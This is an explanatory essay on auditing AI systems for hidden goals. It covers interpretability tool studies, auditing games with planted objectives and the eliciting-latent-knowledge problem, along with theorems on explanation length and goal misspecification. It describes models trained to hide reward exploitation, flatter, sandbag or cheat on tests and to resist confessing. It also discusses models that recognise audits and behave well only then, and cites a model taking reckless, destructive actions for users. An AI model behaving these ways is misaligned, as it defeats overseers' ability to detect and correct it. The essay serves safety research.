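None of the tools helped on these 1,294 claims, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and after an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

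The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would stop recommending it if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural language autoencoder's output gave no sign that Gemma was representing the relevant difference between types of model, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would change nothing. In another case, Gemma filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output mentioned many famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

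These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints of a causal link were common, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

An important limit of the study is that anyone able to run Gemma can test an edit directly, without a tool to predict the outcome. Companies use these tools for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The tools may do better on such questions, because a state like suspicion could have a clearer internal representation than the cause of a coding mistake. In a companion post, Karvonen and colleagues still call the result discouraging for these harder cases, and conclude that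 causal claims from the tools are only suggestive evidence.

The study supports partial accounts more than it supports tools that look inside the network. CHIVE finds the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts alone, at a cost of a dollar or two each. The explanations it writes can be wrong or incomplete, but the measured effect of each edit does not depend on them.

### Blind audits for hidden goals

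Researchers test whether auditors can find a hidden objective by planting one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward system and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a later game, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

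People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the Marks game to AI agents with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the agents had failed independently, four would have been enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. Either they tended to make the same mistakes, or some correct findings were lost when the results were combined.

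Interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may make the results look better than they otherwise would.

One planted goal is a narrow basis for conclusions about auditing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. They instilled each behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

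With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. Tools that work on the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

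A tool could also find the right evidence without the agent using it. In a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

These experiments probably make auditing look easier than it will be. Training on a narrow subject leaves traces, so auditors can simply look for concepts in the network's activity that nothing in the conversation explains. The behaviours in the CHIVE study arose in ordinary training and had causes in the prompt itself, so there were no unexplained concepts to find. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is why the same kinds of tool helped in auditing games but not in their study. Most of AuditBench's hidden behaviours are also habits rather than objectives that a system would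 plan to protect.

### Partial accounts in release decisions

AI companies already make safety judgements without stating a model's exact objective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves.

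Anthropic rates each of these supports on its own as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they make it "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Models' ability to recognise tests could weaken two of the supports at once, because it might have distorted the assessments of earlier models as well as those of the current one. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

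Interpretability contributes to the assessments. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, notes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The analysis doesn't establish that this awareness affects what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues add that most such case studies don't compare their findings with what someone could conclude from the transcript alone, so readers usually can't tell how much the internal evidence contributed.

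Tests that support a claim about behaviour on a stated range of inputs have to resemble those inputs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor system prompts, tools and code from real use. The audits became harder to distinguish from real use, and their score on a measure of this rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits of cheating, though even the improved audits were often distinguishable from real use.

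A safety judgement based on a partial account can change without anyone learning more about the model's goal. In its system card of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

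### The goal that nobody found

The main objection to this view is that finding one hidden goal doesn't rule out others. It may even be a reason to expect another, because it shows that the training process can produce them. Auditing games don't test for this, since the auditors win once they name the planted goal. An auditing agent that fixates on its first good hypothesis would do badly on a system with two hidden goals.

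How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how often the audit would have caught a real problem. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and that the audit never raises false alarms. If p is that initial chance and d is the audit's detection rate, the chance that remains after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

At the 13% detection rate of Anthropic's single agents, a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 8.8%, and at a 42% rate it lowers it to 6.1%. An audit would have to detect about 99% of hidden goals to bring the chance down to 0.1%. The 13% and 42% rates were measured on planted goals. If a system recognises audits and behaves well during them, the detection rate could be close to zero, and a clean result would barely lower the chance at all.

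The objectors would be satisfied by different things, depending on why they object. Gao's criteria point to an explanation so complete that researchers could replace everything it leaves out and the model would perform as well as before. The parts left out would then be unlikely to contain a second goal, provided the test included any rare inputs that trigger it. The commenter who thinks no person can rule out all hidden structure would presumably have to accept something weaker from any method.

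Better audits could satisfy people who worry about the detection rate. They would want audits to have high success against many kinds of hidden goal, including several in one model, goals that arose without anyone planting them, and goals in models trained to resist the auditor's tools. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which most resembles a future system. Judging by current results, audits are far from this standard.

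Developers can also try to make the judgement depend less on the audit. Anthropic separately claims in its report that catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely" to be averted even if a model had pervasive, undetected misalignment. Monitoring and restricted access can protect against such harm whatever the hidden goal is. But "somewhat likely" is a modest assurance, and a more capable system could presumably get around these barriers more easily.

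## Does checking a short pointer require checking what it points to?

Suppose an auditor finds the part of a system that holds its goal, and it contains a fifty-bit address pointing to the system's concept of honesty. On the pointer view, the auditor has read the whole goal. On the complexity view, almost all the work remains, because everything difficult about honesty is in the concept, not the address. The question is whether people can check the pointer's referent, the thing it points to, without going through all of its detail.

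### Wanting things that exist in a model

Wentworth, whose plan for resetting a system's goal depends on such addresses, has also described what can go wrong with them, which he calls the pointers problem. People want their friends to be happy, but they can't observe a friend's happiness directly. They infer it from smiles and conversation, so it is a variable in their own model of the world. Yet they want the friend to actually be happy, and believing it would not be enough. They even care about things they may never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life.

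This causes trouble when someone with a better model has to act on another person's wishes. Suppose a person wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and an AI knows that there are no ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model, it will predict the world badly. If it uses its own model, nothing in that model corresponds to what the person wants. Convincing the person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't give them what they asked for.

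Depression is a more worrying case than ghosts, since little may be lost if an AI burns incense for a ghost that doesn't exist. People talk about depression as one condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other, with no single condition causing them. An AI might predict every symptom better than any doctor without having a variable for depression. An auditor then couldn't locate the concept in the AI, and someone would have to decide which changes in the symptoms count as a cure.

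Wentworth argued that a system can understand a request and still aim at something else. This was a reply to an objection similar to one that some readers raise, that language models have mostly removed the problem because a robot running on one can pass the butter on the table without any theory of reference. Suppose an AI wants a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what the person has in mind and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. It is therefore not enough for the AI's model to contain the right concept, because people also have to know which one it is.

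### When a concept must have a counterpart

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that gives the conditions under which one mind's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Alice's variable is "natural" if she could also work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas is natural, for example, because people can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, one chunk gives them no further information about a distant one.

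If Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. This is because anything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and they share Alice's. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. Alice can therefore be sure of a counterpart only if her variable can be determined from either one alone. If the conditions only nearly hold, someone who knows Bob's variable still has little uncertainty about Alice's.

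Wentworth and Lorell warn that natural variables don't always exist, and honesty may not be one. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but a superhuman system would predict many things better than people do. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some calculation leads from the system's concepts to the human one. It sets no limit on the length of that calculation, which may be too long for an auditor to check.

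Everyday experience is more encouraging, because people can often easily check what each other's words refer to. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which carry very little information, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. But babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, while a language model has only people's writing in common with them, so checking what it refers to may be harder.

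### What the address leaves open

Anyone who relies on a short pointer needs to know which concept it points to, how that concept applies in unfamiliar cases, and whether it will keep its meaning as the system learns.

A researcher can label part of a network without knowing which concept it represents. If the part becomes active whenever a text is honest, it might represent honesty, plain speaking, or whatever a typical reader would take for honesty, because these mostly occur together in ordinary texts.

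The human concept may not settle unfamiliar cases. For example, two AI agents might bargain for their users, each knowing that the other's "final offer" is not final. Some people would call these offers lies, and others would compare them to bluffs in poker. An auditor can't check whether the system's concept matches the human one here, because people haven't yet decided what their own concept implies.

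The meaning can also change later without anyone changing the goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes learning that a particular thing exists from changing one's mind about a whole class of things, which it calls an ontological shift. Its example is a system that people have made correctable, but which then stops believing that human beings exist. A milder case would be a system told to protect fish when it still classified whales as fish. Once it learns that whales are mammals, the same pointer no longer covers them.

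According to the essay, some concepts are much less likely to be replaced than others. The features people already use to tell dogs from other things may be the best ones available, and people today think about dogs much as the ancient Greeks did, although they have replaced Greek physics. The essay predicts that a highly capable system would probably replace human theoretical concepts too, and would coin new ones for its own tasks, as the inventors of chess coined "pawn". On this account, "diamond" and "person" are fairly safe terms to rely on. "Honesty" is harder to classify because it depends on everyday notions such as speaker and statement, but also on belief and intention, which a superhuman system's theory of psychology might describe quite differently.

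### Fifty questions or three million cases

If a system has 2⁵⁰ concepts, as in Carlsmith's estimate, fifty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out any one of them, provided each question halves the remaining candidates. An auditor who could ask "is it in the first half of the list?" would finish in minutes. But the auditor would then know only the concept's position in the list, and would still have to find out what the concept means.

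One way to find out is to look at cases. Suppose the entry is either "honest" or "looks honest to the reader", and the two differ in one case per million. A randomly chosen case is useless unless it happens to be one where they differ. The chance that n random cases all miss is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000),

which falls to 5% when n = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about 3 million. The auditor needs that many cases for a 95% chance of seeing a single difference, although the answer is worth only one bit. At one case a minute, this is about 25 years of full-time work. And the difference matters in practice, because a system that gives a billion answers a day would run into it about a thousand times daily.

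A short goal does make testing easier, though. Suppose the auditor wants to rule out every concept on the list that differs from honesty in at least one case per million. Each wrong concept survives n random cases with a probability of at most e^(−n/1,000,000), so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2⁵⁰ times that. It falls to 5% when

n = 1,000,000 × (50 ln 2 + ln 20) ≈ 38 million.

Ruling out a million billion rivals therefore takes only about thirteen times as many cases as ruling out one. For a goal that takes a million bits to specify, the same formula gives about 700 billion cases. The number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the length of the goal, so a shorter goal is easier to check, even for an auditor who only runs tests.

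These figures assume that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, and that someone can give the right answer in every case. No ordinary reader can do so in this example, because "looks honest to the reader" differs from "honest" exactly when the reader is fooled. An auditor no more perceptive than the reader would mark the deceptive text as honest and conclude that the two concepts agreed on all three million cases.

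Choosing cases deliberately works better than drawing them at random. An auditor who suspects that the concept is "looks honest to the reader" can write a lie that would fool the reader and see how the system classifies it. One such case might be enough, but the auditor has to think of the rival concept first and be able to deceive as skilfully as the system could.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

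Training has the same difficulty as testing, and may favour the wrong concept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, discuss the AI that guards a diamond. The AI's model predicts what the camera will show, and may contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera. They consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?", and training it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

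The reporter they hope for is a direct translator. If the AI's model records what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, which ideally includes all the training cases. If people make any mistakes in those cases, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

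The translator could eventually become longer than the simulator, even though it only has to define a few human concepts in the AI's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. The translator gets longer as the AI's model moves further from the human one, but the simulator stays the same length because people don't become more complicated as AI improves. For example, counting the people in a room is easy with a model made of solid objects, harder with one made of molecules, and harder still with one made of atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the progression could not go on forever, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

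Language models may favour a simulator further, because a system that has learned to predict what people write already has some model of what people believe, and the simulator would not have to build one. The system could represent both "true" and "what a person would think is true", with pointers to each of about the same length. Training that favours short descriptions would then be no more likely to select "true", the one people want.

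The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also considered favouring the translator by penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached, whereas a simulator has to work through the human model's reasoning from scratch. This looked more promising than penalising length, but it fails if the human reasoning needed for the training cases takes little computation to imitate. A later idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could get around this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being more truthful.

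ARC rejects a method once it can think of a plausible system on which the method would fail. The counterexamples therefore show that a translator isn't guaranteed, but not how often real training would produce a simulator. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

The same work gives a reason for optimism about auditing. If aliens gave humanity the program that runs our universe, along with the video it generates, people might need only a few years to work out which parts of the program correspond to familiar things, even if discovering its rules themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right match could be obvious once someone hit on it. This is only an intuition, but easy checking depends on something like it being true.

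### Telling wants from mistakes

A pointer such as "what the users want" is also hard to interpret, even for a system that can predict the users perfectly, because people make mistakes. What they do is a poor guide to what they want unless one knows how they go wrong.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, p(R) = π, which specifies their action in every situation. An observer who knows π completely still can't recover R, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces π from it.

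The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means choosing the pair (p, R) with the shortest description. It doesn't work, because absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits. The table applies four of them to a keen amateur who wins most games of chess.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and simply makes these moves |
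| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Hates these moves above all others, and always makes them |
| The sensible planner with its aim reversed | The sensible reward with its sign reversed | Wants to lose, and is bad at it |

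Anyone who has the sensible pair can apply its planner to its reward to get π, then combine π with a trivial planner or reward to build any of the pairs in the first three rows. This adds at most a small constant to the length. The same construction works from the shortest pair of all, so those three pairs are never much longer than the shortest. The pair in the last row only adds two minus signs to the sensible pair, so it is about as long. The constant is small only in a reasonable programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume.

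They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how biased people are and in what circumstances. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, but what they proved is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

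An assumption about what counts as a mistake therefore has to come from something other than behaviour. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. An auditor who finds the goal "what the users want" would need to know which assumptions the system uses. If a user scrolls through videos until three in the morning, one system might infer that the user loves videos, while another with the same pointer might infer that the user wants to sleep but lacks willpower.

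The theorem is less of an obstacle to reading an AI's own goal. It is only about behaviour, and someone who can follow a network's workings could tell whether a planner uses its reward or ignores it. A superhuman system should also make fewer mistakes than a person. If an auditor assumes that it plans well over long periods, simplicity becomes useful again, because "win at chess" is far shorter than a list of every move it would like to make. But simplicity still couldn't separate "honest" from "looks honest to the reader", because the two are about equally short.

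### Can finite tests fix a goal?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of evidence could distinguish such rivals. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) compares a system that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Nothing observed before that moment could show which system people were dealing with. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date.

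There are infinitely many rules like this, and researchers can observe only finitely many situations. Arvan applies the argument to a network's internals too, since people interpret those by observing them. Giving the system a goal such as "what human beings prefer" would not help, because it might have learned a deviant interpretation of the phrase. Arvan concludes that reliable alignment is impossible and that society must control AI as it controls people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

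If this argument worked, it would also undermine Arvan's own proposal, because the evidence that policing deters anyone is finite too. Scientists reasonably ignore the infinitely many theories on which gravity stops next Tuesday. An infinite set of rival rules can still be very improbable as a whole, for instance if each extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability.

Testing can't replace such assumptions. The 38 million cases above put an upper bound on how often a concept goes wrong in situations like those tested, but not in situations that no test included. This is the strongest part of Arvan's argument. As he points out, no safety test has ever given a language model real power over humanity. A dangerous system also wouldn't need to store a date. It could behave well until it is free to collect gold coins, like the model in Hubinger's talk. That goal is short, so simplicity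 gives us little reason to rule it out.

Reading a mechanism, unlike sampling its behaviour, can settle what it does on every input. A ten-line program that adds two numbers gives the right answer for infinitely many pairs, and a reader can see that nothing in it depends on the date. ARC's 23-bit explanation of its circuit likewise settled all 256 outputs without anyone having to run the circuit. Arvan is right that people can't yet read a large network this way, but this is a limit of present methods and networks and doesn't follow from the number of possible rules. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) offers proofs that extracting a hidden objective is hard in general, even with full access to the model. Those proofs cover a whole family of possible models, so hidden objectives could still be easier to extract from the models that ordinary training produces.

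### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could use chess endgames to measure how hard it is to check what a pointer refers to. Computers have solved every endgame with only a few pieces, so researchers know which of these positions are won. They could train some models to aim for positions that really are won and others to aim for positions that look won to a club player, using only training positions that the club player would judge correctly. Auditors who play no better than the club player would receive the address of the model's target concept, a set of interpretability tools and a limited number of questions. They would have to identify the concept and predict the model's choices in unfamiliar positions.

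The researchers would then vary how often the two concepts differ, from one position in a thousand to one in a million. Over that range, the number of cases needed for random testing rises from about 3,000 to 3 million. If the auditors' work stayed roughly level and they remained accurate, they would have found an efficient way to check a referent. If their work also grew a thousandfold, the tools would have saved them little effort.

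About half the models should have the right concept, so that auditors gain nothing by always being suspicious. A second group of auditors should work without access to the internals, to show how much that access helps. Repeating the experiment on larger models would test ARC's worry that translation gets harder as a model grows. The researchers could also teach the models a chess variant with new pieces and see whether the auditors' earlier verdicts still hold.

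Success would not automatically carry over to honesty, because nobody has a table of solved cases for honesty. A harder version could use biology questions whose answers come from laboratory work that neither the auditors nor the people who trained the model have seen. The model might predict those results well, and the auditors would have to determine whether it was trying to report them or to say what a biologist would find convincing.

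## Must a shorter explanation leave out something that matters?

Any explanation of a large network that a person can read will be shorter than the network, whether it covers the whole system or a single concept such as honesty. A theorem shows that a shorter explanation is always wrong in some cases. How much this matters depends on what the explanation omits and whether a capable system would seek out the cases where the explanation is wrong.

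### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* treats an AI system as a function f, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and has a description length K(g) within a set threshold. The error of g is the distance between its outputs and those of f, either averaged over the inputs that occur in practice or measured at the input where they differ most.

The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

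The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of K, but it guarantees only one disagreement and doesn't show where it occurs. Rao adds a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible change in a single output. This bound is the same however many bits too short the explanation is.

The theorem also applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. The statement "This system never opens the valve while the safety switch is off" does not specify what the system does when the switch is on, so the theorem sets no minimum length for it.

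### A function of twenty bits

A function that takes 20 bits as input and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a coin toss decided each answer, stating the function exactly would take about 1.05 million bits, one for each answer.

Allowing errors helps less than one might hope. Someone could store four fifths of the answers, about 839,000 bits, and say "no" to all other inputs. Half of those guesses would be wrong, so the overall error would be 10%. A cleverer code spreads the errors across the whole table. According to rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, the best code for an error rate δ needs about

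2²⁰ × (1 − H(δ)) bits, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

| Share of wrong answers allowed | Bits needed for a random function |
|---|---|
| None | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 |
| 50% | Almost none |

Rao makes the stronger claim that explanations of almost all random functions must be wrong at least 25% of the time unless they come within about 20 bits of the full length. The table shows that this can't be right. Rao uses a counting argument to show that there are too few short explanations to approximate most functions, but the argument works only for explanations of up to about 189,000 bits.

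The majority function has just as many inputs. It outputs yes if more than ten of them are 1, and one line of code states it exactly. How short an explanation can be therefore depends on how much pattern the function contains.

Many functions only partly follow a pattern. Suppose a system follows the majority rule on every input except one. Naming the exception takes about 20 more bits, and an explanation that omits it is right on 99.9999% of inputs. That explanation would be equally accurate whether the exception was a harmless oddity or a hidden trigger for a disaster.

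A function that takes many bits to describe can also have a simple property that matters. Suppose a system answers yes exactly when one input, a safety switch, is on and a random function of the other 19 inputs also gives yes. An exact description of the system takes about 524,000 bits. But anyone who can see how the switch is connected can tell, without knowing the random function, that the system never answers yes while the switch is off.

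### Local explanations and regulation

People often want to know about one decision, such as why a bank refused a particular loan. Rao calls an explanation local if it only has to match the system near a given input. For any length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate at its worst point as the best global one, because the global explanation can also be used as a local one.

Local explanations can be very short if the system's output changes slowly. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, a single number describes it to within δ for every input within a distance of δ/L from the chosen one. Rao claims that explanations of wider neighbourhoods are almost as short, but the proof divides such a neighbourhood into many small regions and leaves out the bits needed to record the output in each. With ten input dimensions, a neighbourhood ten times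 as wide could require around ten billion values. Even good local explanations give no information about a region that nobody has examined.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of AI systems, tolerate some error, or accept explanations that people can't interpret. Rao suggests that this result may conflict with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to stay accurate while being transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

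Rao is right that a complex system can't meet a demand for "full explainability" unless the demand specifies an acceptable error. But interpreting an output doesn't require reproducing the whole function. The impossibility proof also assumes that the error grows as systems become more complex, which the lower bound doesn't show. A system with 40 input bits could follow a simple rule, with random exceptions for one input in a million. Listing the exceptions would take about 23 million bits, but the rule alone would be wrong only for those inputs. Whether regulators could ignore that error would depend on what the system did in those cases.

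### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than Rao. The argument compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules written by engineers after interviewing specialists. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
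2. A set of human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that such rules can't capture.

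The term "expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 covers every possible set of readable rules, but the historical evidence for step 4 covers only the rules that people managed to write. Cheng quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". That limit may well explain why interviews with experts failed, but researchers who extract rules from a trained network don't depend on interviews.

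"Human-readable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people can read each rule, in which case a list of every multiplication and addition in a language model qualifies, and that list is exactly as capable as the model. If it means that one person can understand the whole set of rules, the argument shows at most that a language model has no short and complete description, which is a much weaker conclusion and close to Rao's.

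Cheng argues that no number of discrete rules can capture variables that continuously affect each other. Cheng's example is a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Chinese text, in which a cook carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the depth of the blade, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. But language models run on digital computers, which store every weight in a finite number of bits. Newton's law of gravitation also fits on one line, although every planet continuously pulls on every other.

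Even a sound version of the argument would show only that the rules leave something out. The omissions could be mostly odd habits that nobody values, while some valuable abilities can be partly explained, like the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Cheng also rules out asking a model to explain itself, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem limits what such a system can prove, and its proof relies on arithmetic being able to describe its own rules.

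Cheng is more moderate in practical advice, accepting that partial explanations can narrow dangerous blind spots and wanting safety to depend mainly on restricting what a system can reach. Cheng's argument is separate from Stephen Wolfram's, which concerns processes whose outcome nobody can predict without running them.

### When a small error in a goal does great harm

If an explanation of behaviour is wrong about some inputs, the error matters about as often as those inputs come up. An error in a goal can matter far more, because a capable system looks for the states its goal rates highest. If the goal overrates one terrible state, the system may steer towards it.

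*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. People rate the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one train turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The AI agrees about the first three settings but rates the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and the AI could agree with people about all but one of them and still choose the crash.

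Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, being wrong about a single state is enough to make a goal catastrophic. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic goal usually has to be wrong about all of those as well, so people can tolerate larger errors. The proofs establish that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be close to what people want.

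The direction of an error matters as well as its size. An AI that rated the 0.4 setting at 0.1 would also be wrong about one state in four, but it would still send both trains straight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in training rewards and lists a high reward for a bad output as the best-known harmful kind. A middling reward for a bad output can also do harm by slowing the improvement of a model that already tends to produce that output.

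### Leaving out something people value

A goal can also leave out something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of L attributes. People's utility rises continuously with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI's goal rises with only some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

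Their first result is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources for something its goal includes.

Their second result gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. The main condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that resources allow and that people rate at u or higher is compact. Here that means nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without running out of resources or falling below u. If so, then for any incomplete goal and any u, people's utility ends up at or below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

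Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. People's utility is x + y, resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the AI maximises happiness alone. The first two rows below are Neth's cases, and the third lowers the minimum for beauty.

| Starting happiness and beauty | Floor for beauty | Final happiness and beauty | Change in people's utility |
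|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 4.25 and 0 | 6 to 4.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4.25 and 0 | 4 to 4.25 |
| 3 and 3 | −10 | 4.32 and −10 | 6 to −5.68 |

Lowering the floor leads the AI to give up ten more units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness. In the second row, however, the incomplete goal leaves people better off than they were before.

Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition, because it doesn't guarantee harm when the floor is high. It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get, although incomplete goals can do harm there too. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and that every feasible state in which it falls to the floor is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, an AI that settles on the best state for its incomplete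 goal leaves people worse off than before. It holds in the first row and fails in the second. An auditor could apply it by asking whether any amount of what the goal includes could make up for losing all of something it omits.

A complete list of an AI's values would not remove the danger. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI whose goals include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them differently from its owners, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

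An AI's goal can also give positive value to something that people only put up with. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state to reach a very good one, then waits a long time before it can try again. Similarly, suppose a day of queueing for concert tickets is worth −1, the concert is worth 20, and a hundred ordinary days, each worth 0, pass between concerts. An assistant that mistakenly valued queueing at +1 would have its user queue every day and never attend, because it would count that as 1 point a day, compared with about 0.2 for going to the concerts.

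### How much information a safe goal needs

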